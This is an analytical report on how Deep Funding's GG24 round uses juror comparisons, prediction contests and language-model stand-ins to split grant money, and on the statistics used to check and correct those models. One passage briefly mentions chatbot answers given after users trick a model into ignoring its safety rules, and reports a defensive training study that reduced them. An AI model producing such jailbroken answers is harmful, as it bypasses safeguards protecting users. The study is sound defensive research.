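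Large multipliers had a bigger effect than large numbers of answers. When Gasquez left out the juror who made the most comparisons, 23, the weights changed by 5.5% on average. The juror whose removal changed the weights by 34% made only 17 comparisons. Giving every juror the same total influence would not solve the problem, because it would reduce this juror's influence by only about a third.

In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez suggests naming the jurors so that they can build a reputation, perhaps based on how close their answers come to the final weights. He notes that this would favour average opinions. A juror who wanted a good reputation would try to predict the other jurors' answers, which is what the models are meant to do.

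### How a 60% majority can win every decision

Even a jury that perfectly represents the community can produce a one-sided model. Suppose 60% of the jurors work on clients and 40% on developer tools. The client developers think every client matters more than every tool, the tool developers think the opposite, and everyone considers items of the same kind equally important. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices scores each client ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than each tool.

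If a funder uses these scores to divide money between one client and one tool, the client gets 60% and the tool 40%, which matches their support. But if the funder uses them to choose between the two, it will always choose the client. With 80 places in a round and at least 80 clients among the candidates, no tool would get in, the same result as if the tool developers had never voted.

A contest can also favour the majority. If it counts correctly predicted winners, an entrant who always picks the client will be right on 60% of the comparisons between a client and a tool, while one who imitates the tool developers will be right on 40%. An entrant who matches the jury's split, picking clients 60% of the time and tools 40%, will be right on only 52%. The organisers would therefore choose the model that always picks the client and ignores the minority.

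*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million users of the Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Its method estimates each person's priorities as a list of numbers, then averages the lists to make one artificial voter.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed how this averaging affects a minority. They represent each group's priorities as an arrow of length 1, and a group prefers whichever option lies further in its arrow's direction. If the angle between the two groups' arrows is θ, the groups disagree on a fraction θ/180° of all pairs of options.

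The average arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the angle φ between the average and the majority's arrow satisfies

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ),

and the minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputes. For a minority of 40%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
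|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority loses most when its views are furthest from the majority's. If the two groups have exactly opposite preferences, the minority only shortens the average preference vector, which doesn't change any choice. The minority does even worse when people answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of strategies, the majority wins every dispute.

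Their deliberately simple model treats each group as unanimous and lets people state their priorities exactly. They also consider letting one randomly chosen person decide each case. Over many cases, a 40% minority would then win about 40% of the disputes, and nobody would gain by lying, but each decision would depend on chance.

Another approach is to share out wins proportionally across a series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compared rules that do this with a single model trained on everyone's Moral Machine answers. The model behaved much like approval voting, where the option with the most supporters wins, which suggests that it favours majority opinions. In the example with 80 places, a proportional rule would reserve about 32 for the tool developers' choices. For an eligibility list, this works better than a ranking with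 a cut-off, but somebody has to decide which groups count.

### What Bradley–Terry does with hidden groups

Chatbot companies usually train the reward model on their raters' pooled choices, without identifying who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

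With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks items by Borda count, the average chance that an item beats each of the others. An item can therefore rank first even though most people prefer another. Suppose 60% of jurors rank three projects X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y beats X only 40% of the time but always beats Z, so its average is 70% and it ranks first.

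If the organisers remove Z, X comes first, even though nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed. When the scores come from winners alone, the choice of candidates can therefore change the order of the remaining projects.

A fit to winners also ignores how strongly people feel, which is the problem in the Pell Grant example. Suppose six jurors say that X is 1.1 times as important as Y, and four say that Y is 20 times as important as X. A fit that counts only winners gives X 60% of the money. A least-squares fit of the log-ratios makes Y 3.1 times as important as X, and Huber loss with threshold 1 makes it 1.8 times as important. Absolute error gives the majority's answer, that X is 1.1 times as important as Y.

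Multipliers let a minority show that a decision matters to it, which is another reason to collect them. But the fit can't distinguish jurors with a strong case from jurors who habitually exaggerate, so multipliers give both more influence.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

A single weight doesn't show whether jurors agree. If a project has a weight of 10%, every juror may have thought it deserved about 10%, or half may have thought 1% and the other half 19%. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train a model to predict a range of possible scores for each item, which widens when hidden context affects people's choices.

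One test used chatbot data that combined judgements made under two sets of instructions. Some raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, while others had chosen the one that better avoided responding to harmful requests. The training data didn't show which instructions a rater had followed, but the model's scores were more uncertain where the two goals conflicted. Penalising answers with uncertain scores made the model much less likely to prefer "jailbroken" answers, which a chatbot gives after a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety rules.

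A funder should not copy that penalty automatically. It makes sense to avoid a chatbot answer that some raters consider dangerous, but a project may divide a jury because it serves a minority. Penalising it would take money from that minority a second time. The range is more useful as a warning that the average has hidden a decision the funder needs to make.

Gasquez suggests in *Deep Funding* that developers, funders and users could each keep their own weights for the same projects. The organisers could combine the sets or choose between them, and would have to say openly how much influence each group gets. In Gordon and colleagues' simulated juries, the user decides this by allocating the seats. Deep Funding has too few answers to estimate separate weights for many groups, but it has enough data for Gasquez's other suggestion, which is to report how closely each model matches each juror.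 This would show whether the winner matches most jurors moderately well, or some closely and others hardly at all.

### Popularity in place of importance

A model builder can't measure what jurors mean by importance, so the model uses facts that are easy to collect. Its errors are likely to favour projects that do well on those facts. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, i-anasop found that signals based on stars and forks made predictions of dependency weights worse. Having developers in common with the parent repository was a more useful sign that a dependency mattered. This finding is tentative because it rests on 162 weights from three repositories.

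Popularity seems to be no better at predicting originality. *Field Notebook*, an entrant's study of that contest, found correlations of at most 0.12 in either direction between originality and stars, forks, size, age and recent activity, so each explains less than 2% of the variation. Even GitHub's fork label was misleading. Only three of the 98 repositories have it, although forks and thin wrappers around other software make up the low end of the originality scale.

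Missing data can introduce unintended bias. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, an entrant named James describes a formula that increases a dependency's weight if it is one of the round's 98 repositories. The formula adds a fixed bonus, a bonus based on the dependency's weight in the main contest, and a popularity bonus based on stars, forks and downloads. James applied the popularity bonus only to repositories in the round because reliable figures were not available for the others.

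Take a dependency in the round with a weight of 1% and a combined total of 100,000 stars, forks and downloads. Before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the three bonuses multiply its weight by about

1.22 × 3.17 × 3.16 = 12.

A dependency outside the round gets no bonus, even if it is equally useful and popular. The entry led the public leaderboard for several days, so these bonuses may have fit the jury's answers for the three repositories that counted. For the other 80, they would direct money to projects that were already receiving some.

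Other entrants wrote their own opinions into their models. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* raised the starting weight of Foundry, a development tool, by 18% and cut that of its competitor Hardhat by 10%, because Foundry had overtaken it. Together, these changes raised Foundry's weight relative to Hardhat's by 31%. They may well be right, but they reflect the entrant's judgement, and they can be checked against the jury's only if its held-out answers cover those projects.

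The opinions of a few maintainers can also spread to projects they know nothing about. After studying the jury's published weights for three repositories, Ash concluded that dependencies deserved less credit if they had commercial backing or came from the same organisation as the repository that used them. Ash included these principles in the prompts for the other 80 repositories. Maintainers of those projects might disagree, especially about whether a company's funding makes its software less deserving. These prompts had only a quarter of the weight in the final predictions, which limits the damage if the principles don't apply to other projects.

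### Language models with preferences of their own

A language model asked to imitate jurors also reproduces biases from its training. Ash found that every set of language-model ratings undervalued immer, a library that manages changing data. His feature model, which relied partly on those ratings, gave immer 4% of the credit within Hardhat, while the jury gave it 11%. The ratings also consistently overvalued tools built by a project's own organisation.

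Models also differ in how evenly they divide credit, even when they get the same instructions. Ash's prompt for Prysm told two models that the top three dependencies should each get about 20%. Claude gave each of them 20%, while Perplexity's model gave each 15.4%, moving about 14% of the total credit to other dependencies.

Simulated people also tend to disagree less than real ones. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* cites a 2024 experiment by Bisbee and colleagues in which GPT-3.5-Turbo rated eleven political groups on a scale from cold to warm. Its ratings averaged close to those in a large American survey but varied much less. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the size of the gap may be different in current ones. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) raise the related problem that simulated participants make members of a social group seem more alike than they are.

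This matters even to a funder who needs only averages. Suppose half of a jury would give a project 3 out of 10 and the other half 9. A simulated jury that always answers 6 has the right average and looks very reliable, so the funder would see no reason to ask whether the project serves one group badly, or to collect more human answers.

### When a model chooses the candidates

The model that won the trial contest chose 80 of GG24's 201 new candidates and set the market's opening prices. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the operators call the eligibility process primarily algorithmic and present it as a way to avoid the disputes that human gatekeepers cause. But the model was trained on a jury's comparisons of 45 repositories from three established groups. If that jury overlooked a kind of software, the model could exclude new projects of that kind before anyone else judged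 them.

Selection also hides half of the model's mistakes. Suppose 15 of the 80 candidates it chose should have stayed out, which means it wrongly rejected 15 others. Jurors can expose the wrong inclusions by giving them low weights, but they never see the rejected projects, so a test on the accepted projects counts only the wrong inclusions.

The operators could add a few randomly chosen rejects to the jurors' comparisons to estimate how many rejected candidates deserved a place. If 12 of the 121 did, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time.

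Using the model's estimates as opening prices creates a different problem. Suppose the model gives a repository 3%, the jury would give it 6%, and the market's few trades move the price from 3 cents to 4. The model is 3 percentage points away from the jury but only 1 point away from the market. Checking the model against market prices would therefore partly compare it with its own starting estimate. If the final price also sets the payment, two-thirds of the model's error remains in the payment.

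Judged against the jury's answers, which are a better test, the prices Ash copied misallocated about a fifth of the money. Because there was so little trading, most of that error probably came from the model that set the opening prices.

### When jurors see a model's answer

Jurors' answers can only test a model fairly if the model hasn't influenced them, and in GG24 it may have. Niemerg's app, Verdict, showed jurors recommendations from a language model that was told to disagree with Gasquez's weights less than 10% of the time. How closely the jurors followed these recommendations is unknown.

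The same weights also shaped the project summaries. Niemerg writes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that a language model asked to describe a repository tended to produce promotional text. He therefore gave it the project's rank in Gasquez's weights and four sample summaries showing how the wording should change with a project's importance. The summaries became more factual, but a juror who ignored the recommendation would still read a description written to match an earlier estimate of the project's importance. Verdict also listed the repositories in order of estimated value, and one juror noticed that those at the top got more attention.

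Showing jurors the model's recommendation can raise its measured accuracy substantially, even if most jurors think for themselves. Suppose a model would agree with unassisted jurors on the winner 70% of the time. If a quarter of the jurors who would have disagreed switch to the model's choice after seeing it, measured agreement rises to 77.5%, although the model has not improved.

For multipliers, let j be the log-ratio a juror would have given alone, m the suggested log-ratio, and λ the fraction of the way the juror moves towards the suggestion. The recorded answer is

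y = (1 − λ)j + λm.

If the suggested model's true mean squared error is M, its measured error is (1 − λ)²M. A rival with a true error of R, unrelated to the errors in the suggestion, gets a measured error of R + λ²M. The suggested model therefore wins whenever

M < R / (1 − 2λ).

| How far jurors move towards the suggestion | Suggested model's measured error, as a share of its true error | Largest true error with which it can still tie |
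|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way | 81% | 1.25 times the rival's |
| 20% | 64% | 1.67 times |
| 30% | 49% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 25% | No limit |

A rival also benefits if its errors resemble the suggestion's. For example, the entrant who used boosting in the dependency contest included 12 figures from weights that Gasquez had published. Traders have a similar incentive because the jurors' answers settle the market. A trader who expects jurors to follow the suggestions should bet on them.

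Shared suggestions can also make the jury look more reliable. If the suggestion always matches the majority and a quarter of the dissenters switch, the share of answers on the majority's side rises from the trial's estimated 75.5% to 82%, and agreement between jurors rises from 63% to 70%. The organisers might conclude that the new app had reduced noise, when jurors agreed more only because they had seen the same suggestion.

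*First Steps Towards Human AI Ranking Aggregation*, which discusses combining judgements in general, cites recent studies in which people who saw AI advice early could move their own answers towards it. Their errors are then no longer independent, so averaging their answers removes less of the error. Later results are also unlikely to expose a bad suggestion. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), on how people screen ideas with AI, notes that the quality of creative work is often hard to measure even after someone has implemented the idea. A project's share of the credit for Ethereum is at least as hard to check.

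The circularity is stronger for dependencies, because Niemerg used the same AI-generated weights to open the market and to fill in the table that maintainers correct. If a maintainer with 70 dependencies changes five entries, the other 65 keep their suggested proportions, and a model that copied the suggestions gets those proportions exactly right. In the boosting entry, three inputs derived from the suggested weights accounted for 77% of the model's gain in accuracy. The entrant admitted that the model mainly adjusted the AI's ranking and that an independent starting point could have led to substantially different results.

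### The case for showing suggestions

Niemerg had good reason to help the jurors, since those in the trial had no reference point for a sensible multiplier. He describes the recommendation as one informed view that jurors could accept, reject or use to sharpen their own reasoning. He also invited other model builders to contribute recommendations, which would have given jurors more than one view, but none had done so by the time he wrote.

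Jurors liked the summaries, and one called them "the BEST part of the app". Without them, jurors would have skipped more questions or guessed about unfamiliar projects. The suggested dependency weights made a nearly impossible task manageable, and the maintainers used their freedom to disagree with them.

These arguments are strong for summaries but weaker for showing jurors a recommended answer before they give their own. Verdict could teach people to use multipliers by giving them practice questions about projects outside the round, or by showing what share of the money an answer implies. It could also reveal the recommendation only after the juror's first answer, then save both that answer and any revision. The organisers could then see how far each juror moved and score models on the first answers alone.

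### A test with randomly chosen jurors

The organisers could test how much Verdict influences jurors by randomly assigning half of them to a version with no suggestions, a randomly ordered list, and summaries produced by a writer or language model with no access to the projects' ranks. Both groups would judge the same pairs. If the jurors using the original version agreed with Gasquez's weights much more often, the difference would show the combined effect of the suggestions, the rank-based summaries and the list order.

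Assigning some jurors to see no suggestions at all is better than hiding suggestions on random questions. A juror who has already seen several suggestions may have learned what size of multiplier to give, and would apply that habit to questions where the suggestion is hidden.

GG24's 200 comparisons were enough to detect only a large effect. With 100 in each group, the organisers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in agreement of about 16 points. A rise from 70% to 77.5% would be only 1.2 standard errors, and they would need about 540 comparisons in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. They would need more if some jurors tend to agree with the suggestion more often than others.

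The organisers should also score every contest entry separately on the answers of jurors who saw the suggestions and those who didn't. If an entry built on Gasquez's weights leads in both groups, it has probably learned something about what jurors value. If it leads only among jurors who saw the suggestions, the prize and the $350,000 should depend on the other group's answers.

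## Checking the model and correcting it with human answers

If the jury's comparisons link every repository, a fitted scale gives each one a weight. Gasquez's question of why not skip the model and pay the projects by those weights therefore still needs an answer. A model is worth using only if it predicts jurors' new answers better than their old answers do. Gasquez's *Deep Funding* also notes that the organisers have no process for checking how good the weights are once they have set them. He wants falsifiable hypotheses before anyone calls Deep Funding better than other ways of dividing money.

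### A test against simpler weights

One such hypothesis is that the model's weights predict new comparisons better than two simpler sets of weights. One set comes from the plain fitted scale, and the other is a uniform split, which gives every repository the same share and so predicts a multiplier of 1 for every pair. The organisers should fix all three sets in advance, draw new pairs at random from the 4,753, and ask jurors to compare them without showing any suggestions. Because 200 new comparisons can reveal only large differences, a close result should count in favour of the simpler weights.

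All three sets should cover the same pairs, since some pairs are much harder to predict than others. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) used human scores to compare translation systems on six datasets. Scoring two systems on different sentences raised the variance of the measured difference by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

An overconfident model can have a larger error than a uniform split. Suppose jurors always give a multiplier of 5, and a model always predicts that one repository is 5 times as important as the other. Under the trial's squared-error rule, the uniform split has an error of (ln 5)², or about 2.6, on every pair. The model's error is zero when it picks the right repository and (2 ln 5)², or about 10.4, when it picks the wrong one. It therefore has to be right more than 75% of the time to have a lower average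 error than the uniform split. That threshold is about the noise ceiling for the trial's jury. A model that predicts smaller multipliers can beat the uniform split with less accuracy.

Gasquez estimates that the fitted scale would have placed in the top three on the trial's leaderboard, which implies that most of the 30 entries would not have beaten it. In GG24, the scale can't score the 39 repositories missing from the comparisons Ash examined. For those, the baseline could be the median weight of the repositories it can score. The organisers should report results for the two groups separately, since the model may beat the baseline only on the repositories the scale can't score.

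Operators also need to decide beforehand what counts as failure. In the discussion under *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, one of the organisers replied to a sceptic that error is sometimes desirable, because a model may give less than the voters did to a popular but ineffective project, and operators could then prefer the model's allocation. They might be right about a particular project. But if they treat agreement with the voters as proof that the model is accurate, and disagreement as proof that its allocation is better, no result can count against the model.

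### Correcting an average

A model that fails as a replacement for the jury can still make the jury's answers go further. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small number of human answers with a large number of predictions:

corrected average = model's average on unjudged cases + average of (human answer − model's answer) on judged cases

The second term measures how far the model is off on average, and adding it removes that error from the first.

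Suppose a funding round has 10,200 pairs, each with a network program (A) and a developer tool (B), and the funder wants to know how often jurors would put A first. Jurors judge 200 pairs drawn at random, and a model answers all 10,200. On the 10,000 pairs the jurors didn't judge, the model puts A first 62% of the time. On the 200 pairs they did judge, the model puts A first 60% of the time and the jurors do so 54% of the time. The corrected estimate is 62 + (54 − 60) = 56%.

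Its precision depends on how often the model and the jurors differ on individual pairs. If they differ on 10% of the 200, the model wrongly picks A on 16 pairs and wrongly picks B on 4. The gap between model and juror then has a variance of 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(0.0964/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/10,000) = 2.2 points.

An estimate from the 200 juror answers alone would have a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46/200), or 3.5 points. Getting that down to 2.2 points without the model would take about 490 juror answers.

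If the model and the jurors differ on 30% of the pairs, the estimate is still 56%, but its standard error rises to 3.9 points, so the funder would have done better to ignore the model. In this example, the plain correction helps only if the model and the jurors differ on fewer than about 25% of pairs.

### Using the model only as much as it deserves

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid most of this risk by adding a number λ that sets how much to rely on the model:

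estimate = human average + λ × (model's average on unjudged cases − model's average on judged cases)

With λ = 1 this is the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it is the human average alone. For n judged and N unjudged cases, the best value is

λ = Cov(human, model) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(model)),

where the covariance measures how closely the model's answers rise and fall with the human ones. In the example, λ is about 0.8 when the model and jurors differ on 10% of pairs, and about 0.4 when they differ on 30%.

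| Method | Pairs on which model and jurors differ | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of juror answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors alone | | 54% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Plain correction | 10% | 56% | 2.2 points | 490 |
| Plain correction | 30% | 56% | 3.9 points | 165 |
| Tuned correction | 10% | 55.6% | 2.1 points | 540 |
| Tuned correction | 30% | 54.8% | 3.2 points | 235 |

The tuned version never does worse than the human answers alone when there are enough of them, but it can do worse when there are few, because the organisers have to estimate λ from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the tuned version helps only if the correlation between model and human answers exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of human answers.

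*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning that the model reduces the number of human answers needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's answers and the human ones. R² is 0.64 in the example with 10% disagreement and 0.15 in the one with 30%.

Disagreement among jurors limits R², just as it limits a model's accuracy. If jurors choose A and B about equally often overall, and two jurors agree on a fraction a of pairs, then even a model that predicts exactly how jurors divide on every pair has an R² of 2a − 1. At the trial's 63% agreement on direct dependencies, the limit is 0.26, so no model could make 200 answers worth more than about 270. At the 89% agreement on more varied software, 200 answers could be worth about 900, so a model can save the most work where jurors agree most.

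### Why the judged pairs must be random

The correction assumes that the model's average error is the same on the judged and unjudged pairs. Suppose the model overstates A's wins by 2 points among well-known projects and by 10 points among obscure ones, and half the pairs are of each kind. The average error in a random sample is about 6 points. If jurors judge only well-known projects, the measured error is 2 points, and the corrected estimate is 60% when it should be 56%.

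GG24's comparisons don't meet this requirement, because jurors partly chose what to judge. Organisers can favour important repositories if they set and record each pair's chance of selection. For example, if pairs among the top ten have five times the usual chance, each of those answers should count one-fifth as much. This weighting doesn't work when jurors choose for themselves, because nobody knows the chances.

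The answers used to correct a model must also be new to it. If the model trained on them, it will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small. The same is true if organisers used them to pick the winner from 30 entries. When there are only 200 answers, it is hard to spare some for correction alone. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses each answer for both training and correction. In a five-part version, an organiser trains five models, each on four-fifths of the answers, and corrects each model with the fifth it hasn't seen. This gave consistently more precise results than reserving some of the answers for training.

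### Tests on language-model judges

Researchers have recently tested these methods on language models that judge other models' output. They took cases that people had already judged in full, hid most of the human answers, and checked how often the resulting intervals contained the true figure.

In the translation study by Gao and colleagues, 95% intervals based only on one language-model judge's scores were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

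*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival chatbots. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers, and the researchers kept a random 10% of the human votes, between 41 and 49 per rival. For some combinations of judge and rival, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. With the tuned correction, close to 90% of the intervals contained it.

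It did not save many human votes, though. The corrected intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, while the usual formula would have given intervals of 23 to 26 points from the human votes alone. There was little to gain because the judges' error rates imply an R² of about 0.2 for the better combinations and only 0.02 for the worst. A funder with a weak model and fifty human answers would do better to use the answers alone.

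The same study tested an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which works from the judge's error rates:

true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of cases where the judge picks A, q₁ is how often it picks A when people do, and q₀ is how often it picks B when people do. In the example with 10% disagreement, the formula gives 56.5%, close to the other estimates. But for three of the six combinations of judge and rival, q₀ + q₁ was 1.14, which makes the denominator 0.14. Dividing by 0.14 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 7, and the study's Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide.

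These studies estimate averages, but a funder may care more about a ranked list. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the correction to measures such as the share of the top results that are relevant. Organisers could use it to estimate how many of a model's top 80 candidates deserve their places.

A correction also applies only to the prompt that produced the model's answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples given to a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose 29.5 points above the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 on another. Examples skewed towards rejection had no such effect. Organisers who change a model's prompt need to measure its errors against jurors' answers again.

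### Single cases stay uncorrected

Balancing the examples in that study removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers. Prediction-powered inference likewise corrects the average but not the individual judgements. In the example with 10% disagreement, the model would differ from jurors on about 1,000 of the 10,000 unjudged pairs, and subtracting 6 points from the average doesn't show which ones.

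This is a serious limit for Deep Funding, which pays each repository separately. Fitting scores to log-ratios by least squares is a linear regression, which PPI++ can correct, so organisers could in principle correct all 98 weights. But GG24's 200 comparisons are too few for this. If jurors' answers vary as widely as in the trial, the ratio between two corrected weights would still typically be off by a factor of about 4.

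Correcting whole categories is more realistic. If the organisers sorted the repositories into five equal categories and drew 200 pairs at random, about 160 would compare repositories from different categories. The correction to the ratio between two categories would then typically be off by a factor of only about 1.4. Organisers could learn that the model's allocations give too much money to developer tools as a group, but not which tools get too much.

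### Errors by group

A model can have an average error of zero and still overrate one kind of project by 10 points while underrating another by the same amount. After the overall check, organisers should therefore measure the gap between model and jurors for each type of repository, for covered and uncovered items, and for each group of jurors.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a judge's biases as errors in its confidence within particular groups. For example, a judge may be too confident about answers from models in its own family. The method adjusts the judge's confidence after training, which reduced errors even for groups the researchers had not specified. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows a judge's error rates to vary between parts of the data.

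A small jury gives enough answers for only a few such checks. With 200 answers divided equally among five types, each type has 40, and the standard error of its gap is about 5 points even if the model and jurors differ on only 10% of pairs. There is also about a 23% chance that at least one of the five gaps will look significant by luck. Organisers should choose the groups before looking at the results.

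### Intervals on the weights

Payments depend on the weights, so each weight needs an uncertainty interval. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one. The organisers draw a new jury of the same size at random from the real one, so that some jurors appear more than once and others not at all, and include all of each drawn juror's answers. They refit the weights, repeat this 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each repository's results. If many of the redrawn juries fail to link all the repositories, the scale depends on a few people. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) extends the procedure to estimates that use a model, including the choice of λ.

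A repository with a weight of 3% and an interval from 1.5% to 6% could deserve from $5,250 to $21,000 of GG24's pool. Publishing the interval would let the project and the funder see how much of the payment the evidence supports.

A language model can easily produce thousands of simulated jurors' answers, and counting them all can make intervals far too narrow. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses questions with known human answers to find how many simulated responses can be counted while keeping the intervals valid. That number is roughly how many human respondents the model is worth, so if it is 30, generating another 10,000 simulated answers adds no information.

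### Sending cases to people

Jurors' time is best spent on cases where the model is likely to be wrong and the error would be expensive. A sensible rule is to refer a case to people if a human answer is expected to save more money than it costs.

Most dependencies would fail this test. If repositories kept 80% of their money on average, $70,000 would be left for GG24's 3,677 dependency weights, or about $19 each. A few minutes of an expert's time could cost more than that. But candidates just above and below the 80-place cut-off stood to gain or lose several thousand dollars each, so asking jurors about the twenty closest to it would have been worthwhile.

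Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta suggest in *Deep Funding* that, for difficult cases, analysts could investigate a repository and judges could then decide from the analysts' findings. They would also give priority to scores on which specialists and generalists agree. The organisers should keep the judges' answers on these cases out of the random sample, because they chose the cases for being unusual.

### Fresh juries and appeals

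A model that matched last year's jury may not match this year's. Gasquez notes that jurors' preferences change over time and that a project's importance can change within weeks if it releases a major version. He favours recurring rounds, as does the proposal.

Each round should include a new random sample of comparisons so that the organisers can check whether the model's rate of disagreement with the jurors has changed. With 200 answers per round and 10% disagreement, the change has a standard error of about 3 points, so only a shift of 6 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from sampling error. Asking some earlier jurors the same questions again would help to show whether a shift came from people changing their minds or from the organisers recruiting different people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction that remains unbiased when the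 new cases differ from those the jurors judged, but only under an assumption about the model acting as judge. Checking that assumption requires new human answers.

Random checks will miss most mistakes, so projects also need a way to appeal. The market design already lets anyone pay for a jury's verdict on a weight. But projects have a reason to appeal only when they get too little. Suppose two projects each deserve 2%, and the model gives one 1% and the other 3%. The underpaid project appeals and gets its 2%. If the organisers then scale down every other project to make room, the overpaid project still gets 2.97%, and correctly paid projects lose a little. Organisers would need to audit some large payments at random to catch the overpaid projects.

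Fees can also deter small projects from appealing. A $500 fee makes no sense for a project disputing $400, unless the organisers refund it when the appeal succeeds. The organisers should also hold back part of the pool until the appeals are over. Holding back 5% of GG24's pool would leave $17,500 to correct mistakes without asking anyone to return money.

### When to do without a stand-in model

When a round has a few dozen items that the jury's comparisons already link, organisers should pay by the fitted scale unless a model predicts new random comparisons more accurately. This answers Gasquez's question for a round like the trial.

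The budget may also be better spent on more human answers. If jurors would work for $20 a comparison, the $25,000 that GG24's operators set aside for running the contest would buy 1,250 comparisons, about six times as many as the round had collected for its main repositories. Under the earlier assumptions, the typical error in the ratio between two repositories would fall from a factor of about 4 to about 1.8. Recruitment was the main obstacle in GG24, so the organisers would first have to find out whether payment brings in more qualified jurors.

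A model should not make a decision alone if a single mistake could do serious harm and nobody can appeal. Excluding a project from a round is such a decision if the project's team can't ask for a human review.

A model is easiest to justify for the thousands of dependencies that no jury could cover, but even then the organisers need a random sample of human answers. Without one, they have no evidence that the model is better than equal shares, which are easy to calculate but reward projects for splitting their code.
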